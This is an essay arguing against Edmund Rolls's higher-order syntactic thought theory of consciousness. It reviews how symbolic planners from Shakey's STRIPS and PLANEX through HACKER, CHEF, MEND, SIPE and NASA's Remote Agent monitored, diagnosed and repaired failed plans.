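# Are self-correcting symbolic planners conscious? An argument against plan-correction theories of feeling

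## The theory that feeling comes from correcting one's own plans

Edmund Rolls, a computational neuroscientist at Oxford and Warwick, has developed the higher-order syntactic thought (HOST) theory of consciousness since the 1990s. He proposes that it feels like something to be a system that can find and correct the faulty step in its own multistep plan. He offers the theory mainly to explain human experience, but this activity is a computation, and computers already do something very like it. A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of explicitly described actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Since the early 1970s, some planners have also monitored their plans during execution and repaired the ones that went wrong.

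If correcting one's own plans is enough for feeling, some of these programs would seem to feel, which most people find absurd. This is a reductio, an argument that rejects a claim by deriving an unacceptable consequence from it. Nobody appears to have published it in exactly this form. The conditions for feeling come from Rolls and the workings of the programs are documented, but the argument connecting them is a reconstruction, and its success depends heavily on what Rolls requires.

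### Feeling, function and thoughts about thoughts

A driver who sees a red light and brakes has taken in information and used it. Philosophers call this access consciousness, and a machine could plainly have something like it. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the system to be in it. Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, describes phenomenal consciousness as the subjective feeling of having a perception or an emotion, and takes people's ability to report it as the main sign that it is present. HOST theory is about phenomenal consciousness, or "feeling" for short.

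Functionalism is the view that what a mental state does determines which state it is, regardless of its material. On this view a silicon state that played the whole role of pain would be pain. Rolls calls himself a functionalist, in the sense that he thinks a computer with the right type of processing would be conscious. His version is slightly unusual, because he treats feeling as an emergent property of a computation, different in kind from the firing of neurons and not reducible to it. This difference matters little for planners, because a machine that runs the computation has the feeling whether feeling is the computation or merely comes with it.

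The computation consists of thoughts, and Rolls uses the word to mean mental states that are about something and can be true or false. "It is raining" is a first-order thought because it is about the world, while "I believe that it is raining" is a higher-order thought because it is about another thought. The philosopher David Rosenthal had already built a theory of consciousness on this distinction. For Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious if its owner thinks, at roughly the same time, that she is in that state. This second thought need not itself be conscious.

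Rolls adopts the general idea and asks what higher-order thoughts are useful for. He also thinks consciousness requires a particular kind of processing. He therefore objects to global workspace theories, on which consciousness arises once information spreads widely enough through the brain, and he sees no measure of how widely it must spread. Even fluent speech may not be enough for consciousness, which he illustrates with a story about his Oxford colleague Larry Weiskrantz, who used to ask him each morning how he was. Rolls would answer that he was fine, and Weiskrantz would object that he had no right to say so, since he had not reflected on it.

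Rolls's theory of consciousness builds on his theory of emotion. Rolls (2004), in *A Higher Order Syntactic Thought (HOST) Theory of Consciousness*, defines emotions as states that are elicited by rewards and punishers and have particular functions, such as motivating action. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. Fear at the sound of an approaching bus fits the definition, and so does relief when a pain stops. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, limits the definition to behaviour still controlled by its goal, since a settled habit can run without an intervening emotional state. Rewards and punishers can lead to action by two routes. On the implicit route, brain regions such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala work out the value of a stimulus, and behaviour follows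 without requiring awareness. The explicit route uses a chain of "if ... then" steps, which lets a person put off one reward for the sake of a better one. Rolls ties consciousness to the explicit route only. Some patients with orbitofrontal damage keep responding to a stimulus that no longer brings a reward while saying that they should not, which suggests that the two routes can operate separately. He also grants that a computer might perform the functions of emotion without our wanting to credit it with emotional feelings.

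### The plan that fails at its second step

Rolls's usual example of a plan has three steps: if A does X, B will probably do Y, and then C can do Z. For instance, if Anna writes to the landlord, he will probably leave a key under the mat, and then Carl can get in to feed the cat. A system with only first-order thoughts could process this plan and use it successfully in the world, but Rolls says it would not be conscious, however well it handled language.

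Now suppose that C cannot do Z. Carl is standing in front of a locked door. He knows that the plan has failed, but not at which step. Anna may have forgotten to write, the landlord may have ignored her, or the key may be under a different mat. He could alter the plan at random until something works, but the number of possible changes grows quickly with the length of the plan. A plan of ten steps with three ways of doing each has 59,049 variants (the arithmetic is not Rolls's), whereas someone who knows which step failed has two alternatives to try.

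Rolls proposes that higher-order thoughts narrow down which step failed. The system recalls the plan and thinks about it as a plan. Using what it knows about the situation and the probabilities, it guesses that B did not do Y and composes a new plan that avoids that step, such as Anna handing Carl her own key. The diagnosis can be wrong, and Rolls himself uses the word "guess", so the theory does not require proof that B was at fault.

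Rolls (2011), in *Consciousness, Decision-Making and Neural Computation*, starts from what computer scientists call the credit assignment problem, which is working out which step of a process deserves the credit or blame for its outcome. He observes that an error in a reasoned plan does not reveal which step was at fault, and compares this with training artificial neural networks. In a network with one layer, the problem is easy because the reward or punishment can directly correct whichever unit was wrong. With several layers, a training procedure has to pass the error back from the output to the connections that contributed to it. This takes hundreds of trials and an explicit teaching signal, and the trained network then applies what are in effect fixed rules. A system whose plan has just failed for the first time has had only one trial, so it has to recall the steps it took and reason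 about them.

This gives Rolls an explanation of why consciousness evolved, or at least why the machinery that goes with it did. He thinks higher-order syntactic thought evolved because it solves the credit assignment problem for plans used only once, which is a real advantage. He supports the further claim that such a system feels by appealing instead to how hard it is to conceive of a person thinking about her own thoughts without its feeling like anything. Rolls calls the evidence for this link circumstantial and thinks it may stay that way, but he says that people who did this kind of thinking and denied being conscious would count against it.

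Rolls's theory is about plans, so he needs a second step to explain most of what people feel, such as the taste of sugar or the look of red. Sensations and emotions matter to planning, so the planning system must represent them, and he thinks it simpler to suppose that whatever enters a conscious system becomes conscious than that it remains unconscious. In his account, the feel of red is therefore secondary to the correction of plans. He also infers that much animal behaviour may occur without feeling when it needs no flexible planning or reflection.

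### What a system must have

Rolls nowhere sets out his requirements as a numbered list, but across his papers they come to six.

| Condition | What it requires | Where Rolls states it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic plans | Several steps made of symbols, with a syntax that keeps "A acts on B" apart from "B acts on A" | Rolls 2004; Rolls 2020 |
| One-off composition | The system composes the plan for a single occasion, as a speaker composes a sentence; learned routines do not count | Rolls 2004; Rolls 2011; Rolls 2020 |
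| Higher-order correction | Thoughts about the plan that locate the weak step and change it | Rolls 2004; Rolls 2011; Rolls 2020 |
| Working memory | A store in which the system can rearrange symbols as well as hold them | Rolls 2020 |
| Grounded symbols | Symbols that refer to events in the world, in a system that acts there and receives input about the results | Rolls 2004; Rolls 2020 |
| Understanding | A higher-order system that understands what the first-order system is trying to do in the world | Rolls 2004; Rolls 2020 |

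A system can meet the syntax condition without being able to talk. Rolls often writes "language" and "linguistic", but he means the orderly manipulation of symbols, which could take place in an inner code that nobody speaks. The working memory condition is tentative. In 2020 he says that working memory "may be" a component that these computations require, since he reasons that correcting a plan means rearranging its steps. The 2004 chapter has only a forerunner of this condition, a short-term memory that keeps several items in the right order.

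The grounding condition is stricter. Rolls argues that for reasoning about the world to be correct, the symbols must carry all the information that could affect it, including how light or strong a touch was. In 2020 he adds that goals specified by genes anchor human symbols. The condition on understanding is the least developed of the six. Rolls states it in half a sentence and does not separately explain what "understood" means there, which leaves a good deal of room to dispute whether any actual program meets it.

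He also considers whether the system must have some sense of being the same self that was thinking a few minutes ago. He decides that this may not be needed, because people with anterograde amnesia cannot remember what they felt a few minutes ago, but their present state still feels like something.

Rolls clearly doesn't think self-monitoring alone is enough for consciousness. He describes a model of two linked neural networks in which the first makes a decision and the second reads the first one's firing rates, registers how confident the decision was, and can trigger a change of strategy. He thinks this model may have little to do with consciousness, because the computation is simple and doesn't manipulate symbols. His theory therefore doesn't count a program as conscious merely because it checks another program.

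### What Rolls says about machines

In both 2004 and 2020, Rolls asks whether the supervisory processes in some computer programs count as higher-order thoughts. In 2004 he answers that they do not, to the extent that they use fixed rules to correct a system that has no linguistic thoughts about symbols grounded in the external world. In 2020 he gives the same answer but replaces "linguistic thoughts" with "one-off syntactic thoughts", making the passage consistent with what he had said elsewhere about plans composed for a single occasion.

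In both years he then considers the opposite case, a computer that did run a higher-order process to correct first-order, one-off thoughts whose symbols were grounded in the real world. He says that process would "prima facie" be conscious, meaning conscious unless some reason to the contrary turns up. He says the same of a computer that reproduced the connectivity and operation of a human brain. The 2004 chapter ends its discussion with a short specification for building a conscious neural network, which would need a first-order system with syntax and grounded symbols, and a higher-order system able to correct the first-order system's reasoning flexibly.

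The program that Rolls excludes has a supervisor with fixed rules and, beneath it, processing that is not about the world. His two verdicts don't settle the case of a program whose supervisor applies fixed rules to a plan that is about the world, such as a plan for getting a real box through a real doorway. One of his remarks suggests that this program would not be conscious either, since he contrasts the correction of one-off plans with "the application of fixed rules by a supervisory part of a computer program". Yet he cannot mean "fixed rules" in the strictest sense, because every ordinary program follows fixed rules at some level, including the one that he says would be conscious. On a more charitable reading, a supervisor qualifies if it works out what went wrong in the case at hand, but not if it has a ready-made response for each kind of fault. Rolls does not say this, but some such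 distinction seems necessary to make his two verdicts consistent.

Rolls warns in 2004 and again in 2011 that his theory should not be taken to have practical implications, partly because there are no agreed criteria for progress on the question. His 2020 warning is broader. He says that because so little is yet understood about feeling, present theories of it "should not be thought of as having implications". This makes best sense as advice about conduct, such as how to treat a machine. Read literally, it would rule out any conclusion about planners, yet Rolls gives the warning as he turns to animals and computers, and in the same paragraph he says that a computer running the same computation as a conscious human would report feeling phenomenally conscious. We can therefore still ask what his theory entails, and if it entails something false, it is false however cautiously he holds it.

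In 2025 Rolls still presented HOST theory as more computationally specific than other higher-order theories. The publication list of the Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience includes two 2021 papers on the relation between mind and brain and a 2024 paper on human memory and generative AI, but no title since 2020 suggests a new position on conscious machines. In *Brain Computations and Principles; and AI*, Rolls (2026) argues that the brain's computations are very different from those of AI. If so, a functionalist has some reason to doubt that present AI systems feel. The conditional claim of 2004 and 2020 is separate, because it concerns any program that meets the conditions. The obvious candidates are programs that write out their plans explicitly and check them against the world.

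## How the robot Shakey monitored its own plans

One of the first programs of this kind controlled a robot called Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on from 1966 to 1972. By the end, Shakey could find its way around a suite of rooms and push boxes from one to another. A program called STRIPS made its plans. A second program, PLANEX, carried them out and checked after every action whether the rest of the plan would still work, which computer scientists call execution monitoring. PLANEX could skip a step, repeat one or call for a new plan. This seems much like Rolls's system that corrects its own plans, though how close the likeness is depends on how the checking worked.

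### How STRIPS built a plan

STRIPS planned using a model of Shakey's surroundings, written as a list of statements in predicate calculus, a logical notation for objects and the relations between them. For instance, INROOM(ROBOT,R1) means that the robot is in Room 1. A goal was also a statement, and STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would make it true.

Shakey needed to predict the effects of each action, so its programmers gave it a description of each one, called an operator. An operator has three parts. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action can start, its delete list contains the facts that the action makes false, and its add list contains the facts that the action makes true.

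Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain the method with an example in which a robot starts in Room 1 and a box is in Room 2. Door D1 joins these two rooms, and door D2 joins Room 2 to Room 3. The goal is to have some box in Room 1, and two operators are enough to achieve it.

| Operator | Preconditions | Facts it deletes | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
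| Go through door d from room r1 to room r2 | The robot is in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | The robot's old location | The robot is in r2 |
| Push object b through door d from room r1 to room r2 | The robot and b are both in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | The old locations of the robot and b | The robot and b are in r2 |

The delete lists keep the model consistent. Without them, a robot that had gone from Room 1 to Room 2 would be in both.

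STRIPS works backwards from the goal. It tries to prove from the model that there is a box in Room 1, and the proof fails. It then searches for an operator whose add list would allow the proof to continue, and finds that pushing the box into Room 1 would do so. The push requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, with a door from there to Room 1, so these preconditions become the new goal. Since the box is in Room 2, the robot has to go there, and it can go through D1 because the preconditions for that action already hold. STRIPS applies the two operators to its model in order, confirms that the resulting model has a box in Room 1, and returns the plan, which is to go through D1 into Room 2 and then push the box through D1 into Room 1.

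In the program's notation, the second step is PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1). If the last two terms were swapped, the step would describe a push in the opposite direction, so the plan has the kind of syntax that Rolls asks for. STRIPS also composed the plan for a single occasion, although the program could store it afterwards and reuse parts of it.

Planning was slow once the model grew to a realistic size. Shakey's model of its real surroundings had about 160 statements, and at each point several operators might be relevant, so STRIPS had to search through a tree of possibilities. In one set of tests, it took about two minutes to find a four-step plan and more than twelve minutes to find a seven-step plan.

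### What each step is for

A bare list of actions doesn't help much with monitoring, because it doesn't show why the plan contains each action. Fikes and his co-authors therefore stored plans in what they called a triangle table. Their SRI colleague John Munson had prompted them to try a tabular format. Each row contains the facts that a step needs, and the columns show where those facts come from. The table for the box plan, with the goal as its last row, looks like this.

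| Needed for | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go through D1 into Room 2 | The robot is in Room 1; D1 connects Rooms 1 and 2 | | |
| Step 2: push BOX1 through D1 into Room 1 | BOX1 is in Room 2; D1 connects Rooms 1 and 2 | The robot is in Room 2 | |
| Goal: a box in Room 1 | BOX1 is a box | | BOX1 is in Room 1 |

The purpose of the first step is now explicit. It puts the robot in Room 2, where the robot must be for the push. The last row omits the robot's final position because the goal concerns only the box.

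From this table PLANEX can read off a kernel for each step, which is the set of facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work from that step onwards. The kernel consists of the facts in the step's own row and the rows below it, except for those that the remaining steps will supply themselves. Kernel 1 is therefore the whole "true at the start" column. Kernel 2 requires the robot and BOX1 to be in Room 2, with D1 connecting that room to Room 1. Kernel 3 requires BOX1 to be in Room 1, which achieves the goal. (Kernels 2 and 3 also include the fact that BOX1 is a box.)

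If Kernel 2 is true and the push has the effects that its operator describes, the plan will succeed. The kernel may not be necessary for success, because the table records the facts used in the particular proof that STRIPS found, and there may have been other proofs (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of the project's reports).

STRIPS also generalizes the plan before PLANEX runs it. It replaces the particular rooms, doors and boxes with variables, reruns its original proofs, and restores only the restrictions that those proofs require. The robot still has to enter the room that contains the box, but it no longer has to start in the room where the box should end up. Preparing the plan for the present goal fixes BOX1 and Room 1 again but leaves the other places unspecified. So if someone wheels the robot into Room 3 before it starts, Kernel 1 still holds with different values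 for its variables, and the robot can enter Room 2 through D2.

### The box plan under three disturbances

PLANEX runs the plan by repeating a short procedure.

1. Test the last kernel, which is the goal. If it is true, stop.
2. Otherwise, test the earlier kernels in reverse order until one is true.
3. Carry out the step that belongs to that kernel, then go back to 1.
4. If no kernel is true, call STRIPS to make a new plan.

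If nothing goes wrong, the three kernels become true in order and the robot carries out both steps. Making a new plan after every step would also have dealt with surprises, but Fikes and colleagues rejected this as too inefficient. They give no examples of the box plan going wrong, but their table and procedure determine what PLANEX would do if it did.

If someone carries BOX1 into Room 1 while the robot is on its way to Room 2, and the model records the change, Kernel 3 becomes true, so PLANEX stops and the robot never makes the push. PLANEX would not stop if someone had put a different box in Room 1, even though the goal was to have any box there, because the program ties the goal to BOX1 when it prepares the plan. Its designers chose this simplification knowingly.

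Suppose the robot reaches Room 2 and pushes the box, but the box doesn't move. Kernel 3 is false and Kernel 2 is still true, so PLANEX repeats the push. If the robot instead slips past the box and ends up alone in Room 1, Kernel 2 is false because the robot and the box are in different rooms. But Kernel 1 is true, so the robot goes back through the door to start again.

For the third disturbance, suppose someone moves the box to Room 3 before the robot leaves Room 1. No kernel holds, because even the general version of the plan requires a door between the box's room and Room 1, and no door connects Room 3 to Room 1. PLANEX therefore has to call STRIPS. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the first version of PLANEX, which passes every kernel to STRIPS as a possible goal, so that a new plan only has to reach some point from which the old one will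 work. Here the robot could go through Room 2 to Room 3 and push the box into Room 2. That makes Kernel 2 true, and the last step of the original plan then achieves the goal.

Testing the kernels in reverse order can also make up for a mistake by STRIPS, which occasionally produced plans with a pointless detour, such as an action followed immediately by its opposite. The detour leaves the situation unchanged, so the kernel for the step after it is already true before the detour begins. PLANEX therefore goes straight to that step, improving the plan without having identified anything wrong with it.

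### The world and the robot's model of it

PLANEX tests its kernels against the robot's model of the world, which may be wrong. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, starts from the premise that a robot's software cannot fully model its surroundings, so the robot has to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. His formal account of planning and execution distinguishes the world from the robot's model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them.

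A push could fail because of either kind of mismatch. The model may place the box a metre from where it is, so the robot pushes at empty air. Or the model may place the box correctly, but the operator for pushing is wrong because this box is too heavy to move. In the first case the robot should look for the box, and in the second it needs a better description of what its pushing can do.

Shakey's designers left most corrections of the model to the routines that carried out individual actions. Fikes works through an example in which the robot has to bring three boxes together, but its model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box in the robot's way, and shows a closed door as open. The robot sets off towards the first box and bumps into the unknown one. The movement routine backs the robot away, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to the model and returns control to PLANEX.

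None of the facts in the table has changed, so PLANEX runs the same movement routine again. The routine plans a path around the obstacle, which is now in the model, but the first box isn't where the model places it. The routine takes another picture and corrects the box's position. The first box was already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the step that would have pushed them together. Later the robot reaches the closed door and no kernel holds, so STRIPS produces a five-step route through a third room, after which only the last step of the original plan remains.

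Fikes calls this an "anticipated scenario", so it describes how the system was expected to work rather than an actual run. In this scenario, PLANEX contributed little to the successful second attempt. The movement routine found the obstacle and changed the route, while PLANEX only ordered the same action twice.

### What the robot did

Shakey was a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera, a range finder, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A radio link connected it to the computer that ran its programs. It moved around an area with seven rooms, eight doors and boxes about two feet high.

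In *Research and Applications*, a report to NASA for the year to October 1971, Raphael, Duda and colleagues describe two tasks they were planning for Shakey. Nilsson confirms that SRI later carried out both tasks and filmed them. In the first, an operator typed an English command telling the robot to use a certain box to block the door between the computer room and a room with a clock on the wall. The robot began two rooms away. Its five-step plan took it through a "mystery room", whose contents were missing from the model, and into the clock room, where the box was.

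The experimenters planned to put an extra box in front of the door from the mystery room to the clock room. Shakey's vision routines were to detect the box, measure it, name it BOX3 and record that it was blocking the door, which would rule out the planned route. But the general plan only required Shakey to pass through some intermediate room, so PLANEX could send it through the computer room instead. Shakey would then enter the clock room through the door it was supposed to block, and block that door from inside.

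Fikes and colleagues report the same kind of recovery in an experiment with the robot. Shakey entered a second room on its way to a third, found a box blocking the door between them, and went through a fourth room instead. PLANEX found the detour by filling in the general plan differently, without a new plan from STRIPS.

In the second task, the robot had to clear the door that BOX3 was blocking. STRIPS could reuse the first four steps of the stored plan with different rooms and doors, and add one step to move the box. Shakey also built up small errors in position as it moved. When the estimated error grew too large, the robot could photograph a landmark such as a doorjamb and correct its location in the model.

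*Artificial Intelligence* (Hart, Fikes and colleagues, 1972), an annual report on the project, mentions a 25-minute film of STRIPS and PLANEX controlling the robot. It also says that the routines for opening and closing doors were "fictitious". Shakey could not open a door, although STRIPS could plan to, and two of the five published planning problems include opening one. Another published example, in which the robot closes a window and turns off a light, was imaginary because Shakey could not do those things either. The longest plan in the tests had 19 steps and brought together three boxes from three different rooms, but Fikes and his co-authors present it as an exercise in producing long plans. The detour around the blocked door is therefore the best evidence that PLANEX could rescue a plan in a real building.

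### Where to resume, and why the step failed

In Rolls's account, a system whose plan has failed works out which step was probably at fault, whereas PLANEX works out where to resume. It keeps no record of the step it has just tried. After every action, Fikes's published algorithm restarts the search from the last kernel, using only the table and the current model. If a push fails, or if it succeeds and someone immediately puts the box back, PLANEX may be left with the same model, and it will then respond in the same way.

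The table contains more information than PLANEX uses. Each fact is in the column of the step that should have supplied it, so when BOX1 is not in Room 1 after the push, a program could look at the top of the column and identify the push as the step that failed. PLANEX tests whether BOX1 is in Room 1, but it uses the result only to rule out kernels. A program that identified the push would still have to find out whether the box was too heavy or somewhere else.

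Shakey came closest to finding a cause when the door was blocked, because a vision routine recorded that a box was in the way. But this was a fact about the doorway, and PLANEX treated it like any other fact in the model. PLANEX found that one version of the plan no longer satisfied a kernel and that another did.

Fikes and colleagues recognise this gap at the end of their paper. They suggest three remedies for an action that consistently fails to produce an effect listed in its operator. The system could remove the effect from the operator, limit the operator's preconditions to circumstances in which the action does produce it, or change the routine that performs the action. Choosing between them would require some idea of why the action fails, which later planners were designed to look for. The paper gives no algorithm for any of the three. If Shakey's box were too heavy to move and nothing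 in the model changed, PLANEX would keep selecting the same push.

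## Planners that work out which step failed and why

PLANEX could recover from a failure without identifying the step that had gone wrong. Other programs look for the faulty step, and some also look for the reason it failed. To do this, they need a record of what each step is for, which planning researchers usually express as a set of causal links.

### Following a causal link backwards

A causal link connects a step i that makes a fact p true to a later step j that needs p to be true. The link holds only if nothing makes p false between the two steps. One example is the plan for getting Carl in to feed the cat.

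| Step | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna writes to the landlord | Anna has his address | The landlord knows that Carl is coming |
| 2. The landlord leaves a key under the mat | The landlord knows that Carl is coming | A key is under the mat |
| 3. Carl lets himself in | A key is under the mat | Carl is inside |

One link runs from step 1 to step 2 through the landlord's knowledge, and another from step 2 to step 3 through the key. When Carl lifts the mat and finds nothing, the condition required for step 3 is false. The second link leads back to step 2, which should have put the key there.

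The landlord may have left the key and a passer-by taken it, in which case every step so far worked and an outside event broke the link. If he never left it, the program should next check what step 2 needed. If the landlord has never heard of Carl, that suggests the problem lies in step 1 and Anna's letter, but if he read the letter and forgot about it, he is at fault. The links narrow the search to a few possible causes, but the program needs evidence, such as a phone call to the landlord, to choose between them, and has to guess if it can't get any.

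Suppose the letter got lost. Anna could write again, but a repair program can also search for other actions that would put a key under the mat. If Anna has a spare key, she can put it there herself, and step 3 can stay unchanged. The program also has to check that the new step doesn't interfere with the rest of the plan, for example by giving away a key that Anna needs later.

### When the plan itself is wrong

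Some plans would fail even if every step went perfectly. HACKER, a program that Gerald Sussman wrote at MIT, repaired faults of this kind in its own programs. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) presents it as a model of how someone learns to solve problems efficiently. HACKER has a library of procedures indexed by the type of problem they solve. If none of them fits a new problem, it writes a procedure from its general knowledge of the subject and of programming, and it may then generalize the procedure and add it to the library.

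HACKER built structures out of simulated blocks. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that takes the two parts in that order puts A on B, but then can't lift B without first taking A off, which undoes the first part of the goal. HACKER recorded the purpose of each step, so it could detect that the program had undone a result it still needed, and fix the fault by putting B on C first.

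The causal link from the first step required A to stay on B until the end, but a later step broke it. That later step caused the failure even though it did exactly what its description specified. Tracing A's position back to the step that put A on B would have identified the wrong step, so the diagnosis has to cover everything that happened between that step and the end of the plan.

Kristian Hammond's 1980s program CHEF also repairs faulty plans, in this case recipes for Szechwan dishes. CHEF makes a new recipe by adapting an old one. For stir-fried beef with broccoli, it starts with a recipe for beef with green beans and swaps the vegetable. It then tests the recipe in a simulated kitchen, where the broccoli comes out soggy.

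CHEF explains this result by working back through the physical causes. The beef gave off liquid as it cooked, the liquid stayed in the pan, and the broccoli cooked in it. No step in the recipe was meant to produce liquid, so a list of each step's intended effects would not have revealed the problem. *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* (Hammond, 1987) proposes that such a causal explanation can also guide the repair. CHEF describes the failure in general terms, as a side effect of one step spoiling the conditions for a simultaneous step, and uses this description to find abstract repair strategies, such as separating the two steps. It then turns a strategy into a specific change. The new recipe cooks the beef and the broccoli separately and combines them at the end.

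The strategy of separating two steps also applies outside cooking, which makes CHEF more flexible than a program with a stored remedy for soggy broccoli. CHEF can also learn from a single failure to avoid the same problem in later recipes. But its explanations only had to be right about a simulated kitchen whose physics its programmers had written.

### When the plan is sound and the world isn't

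Robots face the opposite difficulty, since a sensible plan can fail when an arm slips or a camera gives the wrong distance. In the 1970s, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) was developing a robot to explore other planets, with two television cameras, a laser rangefinder and a mechanical arm on a four-wheeled vehicle. Signals from Earth would take too long for people to direct its every movement, so the robot needed to recover from small failures by itself. *Error Recovery in Robot Systems* (Srinivas, 1977) describes MEND, a program meant to do this.

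Srinivas objected that earlier planners responded to a failure by planning again from wherever the robot had ended up, without trying to work out what had happened. He also considered HACKER's method impractical for a robot because it relied on stored descriptions of earlier states of the world. MEND uses only current information and a record of the actions already taken. For each action, its programmers listed the ways it can fail, the signs that tell those failures apart, and what to do about them. The possible reasons for a failure fall into four groups.

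- An operational error arises in the action itself, as when the arm strays from its course.
- An information error comes from relying on something false, such as a wrong position for a rock.
- A precondition error occurs when a condition that the action needed was not in fact true.
- A constraint error involves a condition that the robot has no means of changing, such as a rock that it can't move.

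One of Srinivas's examples is a plan to pick up a rock. The robot is supposed to locate the rock with its cameras, open its fingers, move its hand around the rock, and close its fingers. At the third step, the hand bumps into the rock.

MEND begins with six possible reasons for the failure. It can rule out two immediately because it checked before the movement that the hand was open and empty. The robot has picked up this rock before, so the rock isn't too big to grasp. The hand stopped close to the rock, so a collision with another obstacle is unlikely. The remaining possibilities are an error by the arm or a wrong position for the rock.

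To decide between them, MEND compares the hand's actual position with the position it was supposed to reach. If they differ in the direction in which the fingers open and close, the arm was at fault, and moving the hand again should be enough. If not, the arm went where it was supposed to, so the robot's information about the rock's position was wrong. MEND then searches its record for the action that supplied this information and finds that it was the first step. The list for that action includes an inaccuracy that can go unnoticed at the time. MEND patches the plan so that the robot brings its hand near the rock, measures the rock's position relative to the hand, and tries again.

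This is very close to the process that Rolls describes. The third step of a plan fails, and the program traces the failure to the first step and changes the plan accordingly. Sometimes the cause is uncertain. If the fingers close on nothing, the rock may have slid out of them or never been between them. MEND chooses the explanation with the higher severity rating, which its programmers assigned in advance.

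The lists also limit what MEND can diagnose. If the hand hits the rock again after the more careful measurement, MEND abandons the plan and calls for human help, because its lists include no way for that measurement to go wrong. It can't handle a condition that one step achieves and a later step destroys, which Srinivas thought a good planner should have prevented anyway. He left out changes made by other agents, so MEND could not have explained a stolen key.

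Finding the cause of a failure isn't always the best way to recover from it. Srinivas gave MEND a second method, which ignores the cause and works out where the hand is in relation to the rock. If the left finger has landed on the rock, the hand should search to the left, whether the error came from the arm or the camera. He preferred this method for errors in the rock's position because it could avoid another slow use of the cameras.

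Srinivas built a first version of MEND, but his thesis mainly describes a second one that he had not fully implemented or connected to the robot. His examples are therefore better evidence of how such a diagnosis can work than of how often it succeeded on real rocks.

A later control program from Dresden, which ran on a common type of mobile robot, combined sensing with a search for explanations. Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003), in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, tested it on two office delivery scenarios. A robot that gets stuck may have lost track of its position, met a person, hit a bump in the floor or come to a closed door. The program normally assumes that none of these things will happen. When an action fails, it checks these assumptions in a fixed order of preference to find the most likely explanation, corrects its model of the world, and can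 then make a new plan.

### From an unexpected event to the steps it affects

Sacerdoti (1980), in *Plan Generation and Execution For Robotics*, still listed dynamic plan repair among the problems needing more research. David Wilkins took up this problem at SRI with a planner called SIPE. SIPE plans at several levels of detail, expanding a general step such as delivering a parcel into more specific ones, and stores the reasons for the steps along with the plan.

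Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, divides repair into four tasks: learning about the current situation, finding the problems it causes for the plan, devising changes to fix them, and making sure the changes don't conflict with the remaining steps. SIPE does the last two together by producing only fixes that will work.

MEND starts from a failed action and searches back for its cause, whereas SIPE starts from an event and searches ahead for the parts of the plan that depend on what has changed. Before the robot reaches a door that someone has locked, SIPE can find the steps that required the door to be open, and it leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

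SIPE has six operations for changing a plan. One, REINSTANTIATE, replaces an object in the plan with another, such as a different door. Others insert new goals or retry a step. SIPE then calls its ordinary planner to work out how to achieve any new goals. It can also shorten a plan when an unexpected event has made some steps unnecessary. Wilkins says SIPE handles many small errors but not drastic changes.

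SIPE must be given a correct statement that the door is locked. Wilkins deliberately set aside the problem of producing such statements from a camera or other sensors. SIPE therefore works out why the event matters to the plan but doesn't need to work out why it happened, which is the part of diagnosis Srinivas had worked on most. SIPE's repairs, however, are more general than MEND's.

### Real and simulated faults on Deep Space 1

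In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent temporary control of Deep Space 1, an uncrewed spacecraft that was testing new technologies. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes its main parts. A planner produced a schedule of activities, and an executive carried it out. A third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults and recommended ways to recover from them.

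Livingstone used models of how the spacecraft's components behave when working and when failed in various ways. It searched for a combination of working and failed components consistent with the sensor readings, so it could infer the condition of a part that no sensor measured directly. If the executive could not carry out or repair its current plan, it put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

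Livingstone looked for a faulty component, whereas MEND looked for a faulty step. Livingstone could infer that a switch was stuck, and the executive then dealt with the consequences for the plan. A planner can still need this information, since a plan that requires the switch to move will fail however the other steps are arranged.

All the test faults were simulated but presented to Remote Agent as real. In one scenario, the spacecraft's camera switch appeared to be stuck on. The plan to turn the camera off failed, and the planner produced another plan that left it on. The journalist McHale reported that Remote Agent also correctly distinguished a faulty device from a faulty sensor, and that it responded to a thruster stuck off by switching to another set.

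Two real problems also arose during the week. On the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent failed to stop the ion engine's thrust because two processes in its executive were each waiting for the other. This fault had not occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. People monitoring the flight noticed the problem, used low-level commands to gather information, and stopped the experiment after it had achieved about 70 per cent of its objectives. They found the cause by late that afternoon.

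The team began a shorter run on 21 May to complete the remaining objectives. This time, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's condition was no longer accurate. The mismatch was harmless, and the rest of the run went ahead.

Nayak and colleagues report that the experiment met all its objectives, and the flight shows that a program in charge of a real spacecraft could diagnose simulated faults and make new plans in response. The program did not diagnose either of the two real faults. The first was in the executive's own code, whereas Livingstone was designed to infer the state of the spacecraft.

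### Repairing a plan or making a new one

Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed in 1995 that, in the worst case, modifying an old plan takes as much computation as making a new one. It can be strictly harder if the new plan must keep as much of the old one as possible, because the program then has to find a plan that works and also establish that no other working plan would preserve more.

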